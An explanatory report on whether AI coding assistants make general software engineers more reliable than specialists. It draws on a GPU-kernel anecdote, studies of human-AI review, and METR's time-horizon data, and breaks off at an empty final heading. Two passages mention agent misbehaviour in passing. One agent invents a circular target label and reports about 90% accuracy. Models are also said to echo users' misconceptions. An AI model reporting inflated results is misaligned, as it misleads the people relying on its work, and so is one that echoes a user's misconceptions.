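# Do AI coding assistants make general software engineers more reliable than specialists in their own areas?

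## The claim and the three comparisons it can mean

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to help people write or change software. The simplest ones suggest the rest of a line while the programmer types. A coding agent can read a project's files, edit them, run the compiler or the tests, read the error messages and try again until it has a result to return. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that one instruction to the company's agent, Claude Code, sets off about ten such actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Tools like these let programmers attempt work they never trained for. Some people in the industry have concluded that specialists matter less than they used to, and a bold version of that view holds that a general software engineer with an assistant now gets a specialist's work right more often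 than the specialist does.

One such attempt involved a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once. Specialists mostly write kernels with CUDA, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia. *The Kernel I Wrote Without Knowing CUDA* describes how its author, a technologist with 25 years in the business and no experience of kernels, wrote one with Claude, Anthropic's model. The author's desktop machine had fast circuits for 8-bit arithmetic, but they went unused because nobody had published a kernel that could use them for the language model the author wanted to run. The author and Claude worked through one error message after another until the code compiled, and it passed all six correctness tests.

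Then the author connected the kernel to the software that serves the model, and the probabilities behind the model's answers were NaN ("not a number"), though the server still reported that it was healthy. One cause was that the kernel processed data in blocks of 128. At a width of 512, exactly four blocks, its relative error was 0.067, which the author counted as correct. At the model's actual width of 704, or five and a half blocks, the error was 0.74. Padding the width to 768 fixed that problem, but there were two more faults in how the data was arranged in memory. After those were fixed, the model could name the capital of France. It ran about 1.3 times as fast as before with 16 or 32 requests at once, but there was little or no gain with eight or fewer.

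That's a lot for someone who couldn't have started the job alone, but it is hard to say whether it supports the bold claim or weakens it. No CUDA specialist did the same job, with or without Claude, so there is no specialist's result to compare it with. The specialists who maintain the library had not yet ruled on the code when the author wrote, and the author still could not explain how the kernel works at the level of individual instructions.

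### Where the claim comes from

Martin Fowler, a long-established author on software design at the consultancy Thoughtworks, made a short version of the claim in February 2026, in notes from a retreat on the future of software development. He wrote in *Fragments* that "LLMs [large language models] are eating specialty skills" (Fowler, 2026). He expected companies to have less use for developers who do only the front end (what the user sees) or only the back end (the servers and databases behind it), because skill at directing the models would matter more than knowing the details of any platform. Among the questions he left open was whether the models would just write code that works around the divisions between specialties without removing them. His remark is a forecast about whom companies will employ. He gives no data for it and doesn't mention correctness.

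Fowler had argued for broad engineers before, in *Expert Generalists* (Joshi, Venkatraman and Fowler, 2025), which describes people who learn the principles behind their tools and apply them in new areas. One example is an engineer who understands Raft, a method by which several servers agree on a shared record. That engineer can resolve a stall in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, that might puzzle several certified administrators. According to the article, a language model helps such a person much as a specialist colleague would, by quickly answering questions about an unfamiliar area, and the engineer's grasp of fundamentals helps to catch the bad answers.

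The same article explains why teams still need specialists. Joshi and colleagues want at least one for every core technology, to answer questions and review the others' work, though one or two are often enough. They write that a team without specialists still gets the job done, but much more slowly, and that a generalist can miss a vital technique without knowing that it exists. On a Thoughtworks podcast in 2025, Fowler called these unknown gaps the biggest danger and gave the example of security, which doesn't come up until something has gone wrong. He and Joshi are therefore arguing for fewer specialists per team, which is a much weaker claim than that generalists are now more reliable than specialists.

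In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at the AI company Anthropic, people similarly reported becoming more "full-stack", able to do work beyond their normal expertise (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*). They disagreed about whether it was better to use Claude for such work or for work they knew well, where they could check its output.

A number often goes with the claim: 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use consists of people taking on work outside their own occupation. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, quote it in roughly those words. It comes from OpenAI, where Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, took a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users whose occupations they knew. They matched each message to a work activity in a US government database and asked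 which occupation that activity traditionally belongs to. Some 61.5% of messages were generic, such as writing emails, 21.8% fell within the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% belonged to another. (Leave out the generic ones and the share rises to 43.5%.)

The 16.8% figure is nearly useless for comparing generalists and specialists in software. It measures how often people attempt work outside their own group, and Chin and Richmond sort users into eight broad groups, such as law, sales and engineering. A marketer who fixes a website counts, but a web developer who writes a GPU kernel most likely doesn't, because web development and GPU programming both fall under engineering. Chin and Richmond also state that they did not observe how good the output was or whether a specialist reviewed it.

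### Who is a specialist

A general engineer is a professional software developer working outside the area they know best. A specialist has years of practice in the task's area, which may be security, GPU programming, data science or one particular codebase. Someone who has maintained a codebase for years may have ordinary skills but still know why an odd-looking line is there, information that won't be in any description of the task.

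Both words describe a person's relation to a task, and job titles are a poor guide to that relation. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python, but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, is an expert at that task. Ma and colleagues had the same problem with job titles when they gave a data-science task to 20 professionals, five from each of four job roles, so they sorted people by a survey of their data-science experience and confidence. Of the eight classed as experts, five were data scientists, two were product managers and one was a software engineer.

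The comparison also depends on what kind of knowledge the specialist has. *Custom Kernels for All from Codex and Claude* lists some of what a kernel writer needs to know, such as which memory access patterns suit each chip and how to choose between two kinds of fast memory. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, wrote this kind of knowledge into instructions for coding agents, and the agents then produced working kernels. Part of a specialty can therefore be written down, and a general engineer whose agent has such a file is still relying in part on a specialist's knowledge.

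AI assistants may not be able to give generalists other parts of a specialist's expertise. In *Fragments* of 13 July 2026, Fowler relays Dan Davies's distinction between contributory expertise, which people have from doing the work that advances a field, and interactional expertise, which comes from spending time talking with those people. Davies asks, but does not settle, whether there is a similar distinction between what a machine can get from a vast literature and expertise that would hold up in entirely new situations outside it. Fowler comments that nobody yet knows where the limits of the models lie.

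### What counts as reliable

Reliability is the share of tasks on which the delivered work is correct by the standard of people who know the field. It is easily confused with how fast the engineer works, whether the work looks finished, and how sure the engineer feels about it. The program's speed, however, can be part of correctness, since a GPU kernel that gives the right output too slowly may be of no use.

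The experiment by Ma and colleagues distinguishes these. All 20 participants had the same agent and 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees will leave a company, from data that does not record who left. An agent given the whole task at once tends to make up a stand-in for "left" from certain columns and then predict it from those same columns. It reports an accuracy of about 90%, which doesn't measure how well the model predicts who will leave. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this circularity. Novices' work was more complete than experts', by 14.6% on average, so a manager who looked only for finished work would have picked the novices. Experts scored higher on validity, 59% against 50%, though with so few people that gap could well be chance. Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their output (a correlation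 of 0.68), but their work was no better.

Engineers in aviation or nuclear power use "reliability" in a wider sense. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts that sense to AI agents and splits it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all separate from how often the agent succeeds. The paper measures consistency by running each task several times, taking the task's success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never the other half scores 1, while an agent that solves every task half of the time scores 0. Both succeed 50% of the time, but a user can learn which tasks not to give the first. Across 15 models, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in this kind of reliability. The share of correct work doesn't capture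 these properties, but researchers can measure it for people too, who can't repeat a task afresh because they remember it.

Someone still has to check whether the work is correct. They can use tests, a mathematical proof, review by a specialist, or simply use the code, and these methods don't always give the same result, as the NaN episode showed. Much of the evidence on AI and code comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels, tests each kernel on five random inputs, all of one size. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical mistakes in nine kernels, and all nine passed a similar check. When Sarkar varied the input sizes and tightened the tolerances, all nine failed. One failed on 13 of 30 randomly sampled inputs but on none of ten with regular sizes,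 much like the kernel that worked at 512 and broke at 704.

Sarkar wrote those bugs by hand, so they aren't evidence of how often models make them. But models do produce wrong answers that look right. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) classifies 683 failures of AI-written kernels, and in 257 of them the kernel ran without raising an error and returned output of the right shape but with the wrong numbers. According to Fowler's *Fragments* of 21 July 2026, the first finding listed from Thoughtworks' second retreat was the general point that verification has replaced writing code as the bottleneck.

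### Three comparisons

"More reliable than a specialist" leaves open what the specialist is working with, and whether the general engineer is needed at all. People who argue about it may have any of these in mind:

- a general engineer with AI against a specialist without it;
- a general engineer with AI against a specialist who has the same AI;
- the model alone against either of them.

The three comparisons can easily have different results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 100 GPU tasks an unaided specialist gets 70 right, a general engineer with an agent gets 80, a specialist with the same agent gets 90, and the agent alone gets 75. The general engineer with the agent beats the unaided specialist but loses to the specialist who also has it. The agent alone beats the unaided specialist by 5 tasks, which is half of the general engineer's lead of 10. If the agent alone had scored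 85, the general engineer would be making its results worse, presumably by overruling it when it was right.

Which comparison matters depends on the decision. Comparing a generalist who uses the tool with an unaided specialist shows whether the tool makes up for missing training. That comparison is a poor guide to hiring, because an employer who can buy the tool for a generalist can buy it for a specialist too. To find out whether the engineer adds anything, the employer can compare the engineer's score using the tool with the model's score alone.

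Real cases rarely fit just one comparison. *How to Beat Unsloth's CUDA Kernel Using Mojo* (Robertson, 2026) describes how Robertson, who had no GPU experience, used AI to take on a challenge meant for CUDA experts. The result ran 1.07 to 1.84 times as fast as a leading CUDA version. This is close to the first comparison, but it is a single success, it concerns speed, not reliability, and it was reported in a guest post on the site of the company behind Mojo, the language Robertson used.

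*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the model alone. Agents wrote every line of the team's prize-winning kernels. In one track, the team's entry with an agent in charge of strategy took first place, and the entry that people steered took second. The agent seems to have done better without people steering it, though the contest may have ranked the two modes separately. All entrants generated their kernels with AI, so the contest provides no evidence about specialists working without it.

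Better evidence requires testing people and models on the same tasks. A human baseline is people's measured performance on tasks that a model also attempts. Those people usually work without AI, so a baseline is mostly useful for comparing the model alone with an unaided person. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, so that apart from the tool the groups differ only by chance. Such a trial can show how an assistant affects general engineers, or how it affects specialists. But researchers can't randomly assign expertise, so when general engineers and specialists both have the assistant, a comparison between them also reflects any other differences between the two groups.

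## How a tool's skill and a person's judgement combine

Whether a general engineer with an assistant gets more tasks right than a specialist depends on how often the assistant is right and on what each person does when it is wrong. A small model makes this easier to see. Call the code that the assistant returns a draft, and define four probabilities:

- *p*: the draft is right;
- *d*: the user notices that a wrong draft is wrong;
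- *f*: the user, having noticed, manages to repair it;
- *h*: the user spoils a draft that was right.

The delivered work can be right in two ways. Either the draft was right and the user didn't spoil it, which has probability *p*(1 − *h*), or the draft was wrong and the user noticed and repaired it, which has probability (1 − *p*)*df*. Reliability is the sum:

*R* = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*df*

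The numbers in this example are only illustrative. An unaided specialist gets 85% of the tasks in the field right. The general engineer notices 30% of wrong drafts and repairs 70% of those, so *df* is 0.21. The specialist notices 70% and repairs 80% of those, so *df* is 0.56. Neither spoils any correct drafts (*h* = 0).

| | *p* = 0.80 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist without AI | 85% | 85% |
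| Assistant alone | 80% | 95% |
| General engineer with AI | 84.2% | 96.05% |
| Specialist with AI | 91.2% | 97.8% |

With the weaker assistant, the general engineer is slightly less reliable than the unaided specialist. The two are equally reliable at a *p* of about 0.81, and at 0.95 the general engineer is 11 points ahead. Almost all of that lead comes from the assistant, which would be 10 points ahead by itself.

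When both people switch from the weaker assistant to the stronger one, the gap between the general engineer's failure rate and the specialist's shrinks from 7 points (15.8% against 8.8%) to less than 2 (3.95% against 2.2%). But the general engineer still fails about 1.8 times as often, because the ratio is (1 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.56), which doesn't depend on *p*. The specialist's advantage therefore matters in fewer cases with a better assistant, but is just as large relative to the failures that remain, provided that *h* is zero and both people go on checking as well as before.

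The real values of *d* are mostly unknown, and 0.7 may be too high for specialists. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, 4 of the 6 experts who trained a model missed its circular label, as did 7 of the 9 novices. For that one error, *d* would be roughly 0.33 for experts and 0.22 for novices, though 15 people are too few for a reliable estimate. The participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without using AI. About 70% noticed that it had wrongly left out certain employees. Nobody noticed that its text discussed what a negative correlation would mean, although the correlation was practically zero. They could have found this error only by comparing the text with the number.

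Surveys suggest that more experienced developers check AI-generated code somewhat more carefully. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), about 45% of professional developers reported always checking AI-generated code before using it, a higher share than among novices or non-developers. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people and found that those with more years of experience read the code more carefully, but the correlation was only 0.27. Only a quarter of respondents thoroughly read every line before running it, and nearly all (99.1%) had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

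### When review does harm

Now let *h* be more than zero. Review makes the result worse than the assistant's own drafts whenever the user spoils more right drafts than they rescue wrong ones, which happens when *h* exceeds (1 − *p*)*df*/*p*. For the specialist in the example, that limit is 14% at *p* = 0.80, but only about 3% at *p* = 0.95. A specialist who spoils one right draft in 20 is a valuable reviewer of the weaker assistant and a harmful reviewer of the stronger one. (Against a general engineer who never spoils anything, the specialist's lead at 0.95 is gone once *h* passes 1.8%.)

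Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision never departs from an answer they agree on, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's correct overrides of the AI outnumber the harmful ones. They examined seven datasets on doctors who made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The pair did better than either member in only three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and harmful overrides outnumbered correct ones.

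One of those four involved radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, the radiologists alone 76%, and the radiologists with the AI 77%. The radiologists corrected 203 of the AI's 306 wrong readings, which gives a *df* of 0.66 in the formula, better than the invented specialist's. But they also overturned 249 of its 1,242 right readings, which gives an *h* of 0.20. That is above the limit of about 0.16, so they made the AI's results worse overall despite being good at catching its errors.

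*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same stubbornness across ten datasets, none of them about code. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Overall, they rejected correct AI answers in about 14% of all cases and avoided wrong ones in about 10%. People who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with advice, as the model would predict if *d* and *f* rise with skill.

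Pooled results from many experiments show the same pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports these effects from that analysis as a gain of 0.46 and a loss of 0.54. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis that is updated automatically, puts the average shortfall at 0.35.

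It's unclear how far this applies to software. Someone who rejects a wrong yes-or-no answer automatically has the right one, so *f* is 1, while a programmer who rejects a wrong program still has to write a correct one. But a programmer who breaks working code will often see a test fail, which should keep *h* low, though not at zero. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which users edit the code an agent is working on, found that mistaken edits can lower the agent's success rate. Models that more often revised or removed those edits tended to have smaller drops.

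### What the formula leaves out

The example gives both people the same *p*, but a specialist may get better drafts by asking for the right thing. If that raised the specialist's *p* from 0.80 to 0.90 while the general engineer's stayed at 0.80, the specialist would reach 95.6% and the general engineer would fail 3.6 times as often as the specialist, up from 1.8 times. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) describes expertise entering when people define the problem, judge the output and refine it, which correspond roughly to *p*, *d* and *f*. The paper also argues that models tend to go along with what users tell them, so a novice's misconception can end up in the draft. Its evidence is thin, consisting of informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at one company, which the paper treats as a source of hypotheses.

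The value of *d* is also unlikely to stay fixed as assistants improve, because people may check a good assistant less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If the specialist's *d* fell to 0.3 at *p* = 0.95, reliability would be 96.2%, almost the same as the general engineer's.

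Some errors are also harder to see than others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that violate only the conventions of a field, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days, regardless of the actual number. The reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of these bugs, depending on how much the code revealed about the error. A general engineer can raise *d* by having a second model review the draft, but that model may miss the errors that take a specialist to see.

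The formula also counts a misplaced button and a leaked password equally. If the errors specialists catch are mostly the serious ones, the percentages understate their advantage.

### Leveller, amplifier or hindrance

Ma and colleagues sort earlier research on AI and expertise into three groups. In the first, AI helped weaker workers most, as in customer support. In the second, experienced people gained more. In the third, AI hindered experts. Experienced open-source developers, for instance, took longer with AI than without it. Many of these results concern speed rather than correctness, but each pattern implies something about *p* and *d*.

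The leveller account holds only if *p* is high and doesn't depend much on who is asking. When *h* is zero, the gap between two people who share an assistant is (1 − *p*) times the difference between their values of *df*, so it is at most 1 − *p*. Suppose the general engineer would get 40% of the tasks right alone and the specialist 85%. If both use an assistant with a *p* of 0.80, the gap falls from 45 points to 20 or less, however good the specialist's judgement is.

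AI therefore widens a gap in reliability only if *p* is low or the specialist gets better drafts. An expects the gap to widen on complex, poorly defined tasks, where good answers are hard to specify and novices can't tell them from plausible errors, and to narrow on routine ones. As models improve, more tasks become routine. An replies that amplification then moves to harder tasks, which may be true but largely leaves open how many such tasks a working engineer will meet. Developers surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* leaned towards the amplifier account, with 38.8% thinking that seniors benefit most from AI and 19.8% thinking that juniors do.

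Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, explain the conflicting results by what they call the judgement burden, meaning how much the AI's output varies in quality and who has to check it. Customer-support agents had an assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues, so the tool already contained those colleagues' expertise. Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI adviser had to decide for themselves which advice to follow, and the stronger ones gained while the weaker ones lost.

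Dang and Nguyen tested the idea in a university economics course by having a tutor check AI-generated study materials before students saw them. Marks rose by an average of 2.34 out of 50, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. That fits the theory, though they acknowledge that extra study material of any kind might also have helped weaker students most. In software, a specialist can fill the tutor's role by writing the tests or the agent's instructions, as Hugging Face did for GPU kernels. This can let general engineers do well even if their own *d* is low.

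The hindrance account holds only if the assistant is worse than the expert. In the worked example, the specialist's reliability falls below the unaided 85% only if *p* is under about 0.66 and the specialist insists on repairing bad drafts. A specialist who throws a bad draft away and starts again loses time but no reliability. The study of open-source developers measured lost time, so it is weak evidence that AI makes specialists' work less correct.

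### Which tasks are left for people

Economists also ask whether automating part of a job makes the rest require more expertise or less. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat each job as a bundle of tasks and assume that a worker must be able to do all those that remain. If automation removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and wages fall relative to other jobs. Removing the easy tasks has the opposite effects.

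Autor and Thompson's main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their numbers in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Over the same period, their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations.

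If agents write the kernels and people only have to describe what they want and run the tests, GPU programming will resemble the inventory clerk's job, and general engineers will be able to do it. If people still have to know that a kernel that works at a width of 512 may break at 704, it will resemble the accounting clerk's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts the second outcome: as work becomes cheaper to produce, the expertise needed to verify it will earn a growing premium, and companies will employ a small number of highly expert people.

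Autor and Thompson's model assumes that someone who lacks the expertise for a task left after automation produces nothing, which fits coding assistants badly. If the assistant is good, a general engineer who misses 70% of its wrong drafts still delivers mostly correct work, so employers might hire general engineers even where checking remains a specialist's skill. Wages also don't measure who makes fewer mistakes.

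### Did specialization help software teams at all?

The argument so far assumes that specialists were worth having before AI. In a preliminary draft, *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, Liu (2025) questions this for teams. Liu studied 64,400 teams from 2017 to 2023 on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, sorting their files into ten types of task and measuring how far each team divided those types among its members. An increase of one standard deviation in specialization was associated with 24.3% fewer lines of code and 2.2% fewer stars, which users give to show appreciation. Specialized teams also took about a day longer to resolve users' problems.

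To test for a causal effect, Liu compared teams that began assigning tasks automatically with similar teams that didn't. The adopters' stars rose by 4% and their lines of code by 21%, but their specialization index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.01. Liu estimates that a fall of that size goes with about 1% more code, so something else probably produced most of the increase. Liu also identified adopters by their configuration files, but some of these files don't spread work around. One kind sends changes in particular files to named reviewers, which could reinforce specialization.

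Stars measure popularity and lines of code measure volume. The outcome closest to correctness is the share of submitted changes that a team accepts, which was 0.47% higher for specialized teams. That share fell by about one percentage point after teams adopted automatic assignment. Liu suggests two explanations for the specialized teams' higher rate: focused developers may write better code, or their colleagues may know too little about the code to reject it.

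## Models against professionals who are new to the task

Much of the argument so far depends on *p*, the chance that a model's unedited work is right. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has measured this on a large set of software tasks and paid professionals to attempt the same tasks. People usually quote the results as a model's "time horizon", such as two hours or twelve, and seldom mention how often the professionals succeeded.

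### How METR arrives at a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a Python script that does it. One eight-hour task is to bring a program for testing trading strategies to 30 times its original speed by writing CUDA kernels for it. The instructions and supplied files are enough to solve every task, and a program scores the results.

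For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. These "baseliners" worked in the same computer environment as the models. METR recorded their screens, discarded attempts that broke its rules on AI tools, and paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. METR is therefore mostly comparing models working alone with people working without AI, although the people could use AI on seven machine-learning tasks of eight hours each.

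METR first gives each task a length, which is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. Someone who gave up after six hours doesn't count. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

*P*(success) = σ(*β*(log *H* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. The fit finds *β*, which sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *H*, the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the bracket is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and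 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's report as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models they tested.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they solve. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

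These figures are of limited use for work that has to be right nearly every time. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

### How often the professionals succeeded

Baseliners succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR leaves the failed attempts out of its task lengths. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for the models. It was about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task.

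*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an independent analysis of METR's data, puts the human horizon at 98 minutes. On the same fitted curve, people succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks. The 22% figure is less reliable because METR would pay for at most eight hours of work on a task, so the estimate depends on extending the curve.

METR thinks the human horizon is artificially low, mainly because of how it paid people. Contractors stuck on a long task could often earn more by guessing quickly or moving on to an easier one. Some people seem to have been bored or interrupted, and METR's staff saw others in the recordings give up on tasks that looked within their ability. An employee who has to finish the job would presumably do better, though METR's data can't show how much better.

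Kwa and colleagues also mention people who lacked the expertise for a task. They exclude these failures, along with those caused by the incentives, because they don't think they can learn much about models from them. But failures from lack of expertise matter a great deal when comparing generalists with specialists. A web developer who fails at a cybersecurity task because they don't know the field fails for a reason that wouldn't apply to a specialist. Better pay would fix the boredom but not the missing knowledge, so the low human horizon is partly due to people working outside what they know best.

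Leaving out people's failed attempts also makes the models' horizons look shorter. If two people finish a task in three hours and a third gives up after six, the task is probably harder than three hours suggests. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The choice of people matters even more, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual baseliners would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

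### Where a model's curve crosses the human one

A model's 50% horizon can be longer than people's even if people do better on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore looks for the task length at which the two are equally reliable. Setting the model's curve (m) equal to the people's (p) gives

log *t* = (*β*ₘ log *H*ₘ − *β*ₚ log *H*ₚ) / (*β*ₘ − *β*ₚ)

Each time the task length doubles, people's odds of success (successes per failure) fall by a factor of about 1.46, and GPT-5's fall by a factor of about 1.76. GPT-5 is more likely to succeed on short tasks, but its lead shrinks as tasks get longer and disappears at about four and a half hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, the lead disappears at 7 hours and 20 minutes.

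Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and its odds of success fell with task length almost as slowly as people's did. Its success curve stays above the human one at every task length in METR's set. The formula puts the point where the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, but that figure comes from dividing by the near-zero difference between the two slopes and, according to the analysis, should not be taken literally.

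The analysis then tries a stronger human baseline, to allow for METR's objection about incentives. It supposes that people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, and leaves their performance on the very shortest tasks unchanged. Now Opus 4.5 is the more reliable only on tasks shorter than 36 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only below 39. The fitted curves give roughly these success rates:

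| Task length | People, as measured | People, stronger baseline | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 73% | 66% | 71% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 61% | 37% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 17% | 33% |

On one-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 is 14 points ahead of the people METR measured and 2 points behind the hypothetical ones. So whether the models of late 2025 were more reliable than professionals depended on how hard the professionals were trying. Some of these success rates are also low. At the task length where GPT-5 matches the people METR measured, both fail nearly two times out of three.

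The crossings near half an hour are especially uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. This may be partly because human time on short tasks isn't mainly a measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that people on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

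### Newcomers and maintainers

Even a highly motivated baseliner starts each task without the context that a program's maintainer has. A maintainer remembers earlier bugs and can guess the cause of a new one, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether colleagues want a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR chose tasks that need little of this context so that the test would be fair to both people and models.

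METR tested how much context matters using five real issues from one of its own code repositories. Its staff had fixed them during their normal work, and METR asked outside contractors to fix some of them too. In one, a script crashed because it tried to save a picture in a folder that didn't exist. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. On the four tasks METR could compare, contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

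Context also seems to have affected correctness. Maintainers graded the contractors' four solutions as they would a colleague's. Two were fine as they stood, one had small flaws but was acceptable, and one needed changes before it could be merged. The last of these addressed an issue about a statistical calculation, which took the contractor 113 minutes and a maintainer 20, and the maintainer's fix got full marks. Four solutions are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a capable professional can spend much longer than a maintainer and still get it wrong.

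METR gave the issues to three models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their success rates were roughly what we would expect from their time horizons and the contractors' times, but much lower than we would expect from the maintainers' times. The issue maintainers found simplest, adding comments to ten Python files, took one of them about five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at it.

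The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what DVC was (it tracks versions of data). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. A general engineer with an assistant would therefore have been well equipped to handle unfamiliar tools, but neither would have had the maintainer's knowledge. Newer agents are much better than those models at navigating a codebase, but they still don't have access to what the maintainers never wrote down.

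These results are why METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. If the ratio from its own code held generally, a maintainer would need about 7 to 24 minutes for the same work. The baseliners had experience in the wider field, since METR tried to give them tasks that suited their background. But five years in machine learning doesn't make someone a CUDA specialist, and nobody in the pool had years of practice with the particular code they were given. A model that beats them is more reliable than a competent newcomer, but may not be more reliable than the person a company would normally ask to do the work.

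The ratio of 5 to 18 probably doesn't hold for long tasks, though. Newcomers spend much of their extra time learning how the code works, and that time doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the job. If the learning takes an hour, a five-minute fix takes 65 minutes, or 13 times as long, but an eight-hour job takes nine hours. Some further timings by Kwa and colleagues fit this. They used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects, for which other people had estimated how long an engineer would need after a few hours with the code. Four tasks with estimates under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks with estimates of one to four hours took them between two and three hours, which is within the estimates.

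As horizons reach days, the maintainers' advantage in speed may matter less, but their advantage in knowing what counts as a right answer may not shrink in the same way. METR's automatic scoring can't detect that second advantage, because code can pass its tests and still be something a maintainer would reject. Kwa and colleagues tried to account for this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or mistakes that can't be undone. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. However, models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

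### The newest horizons

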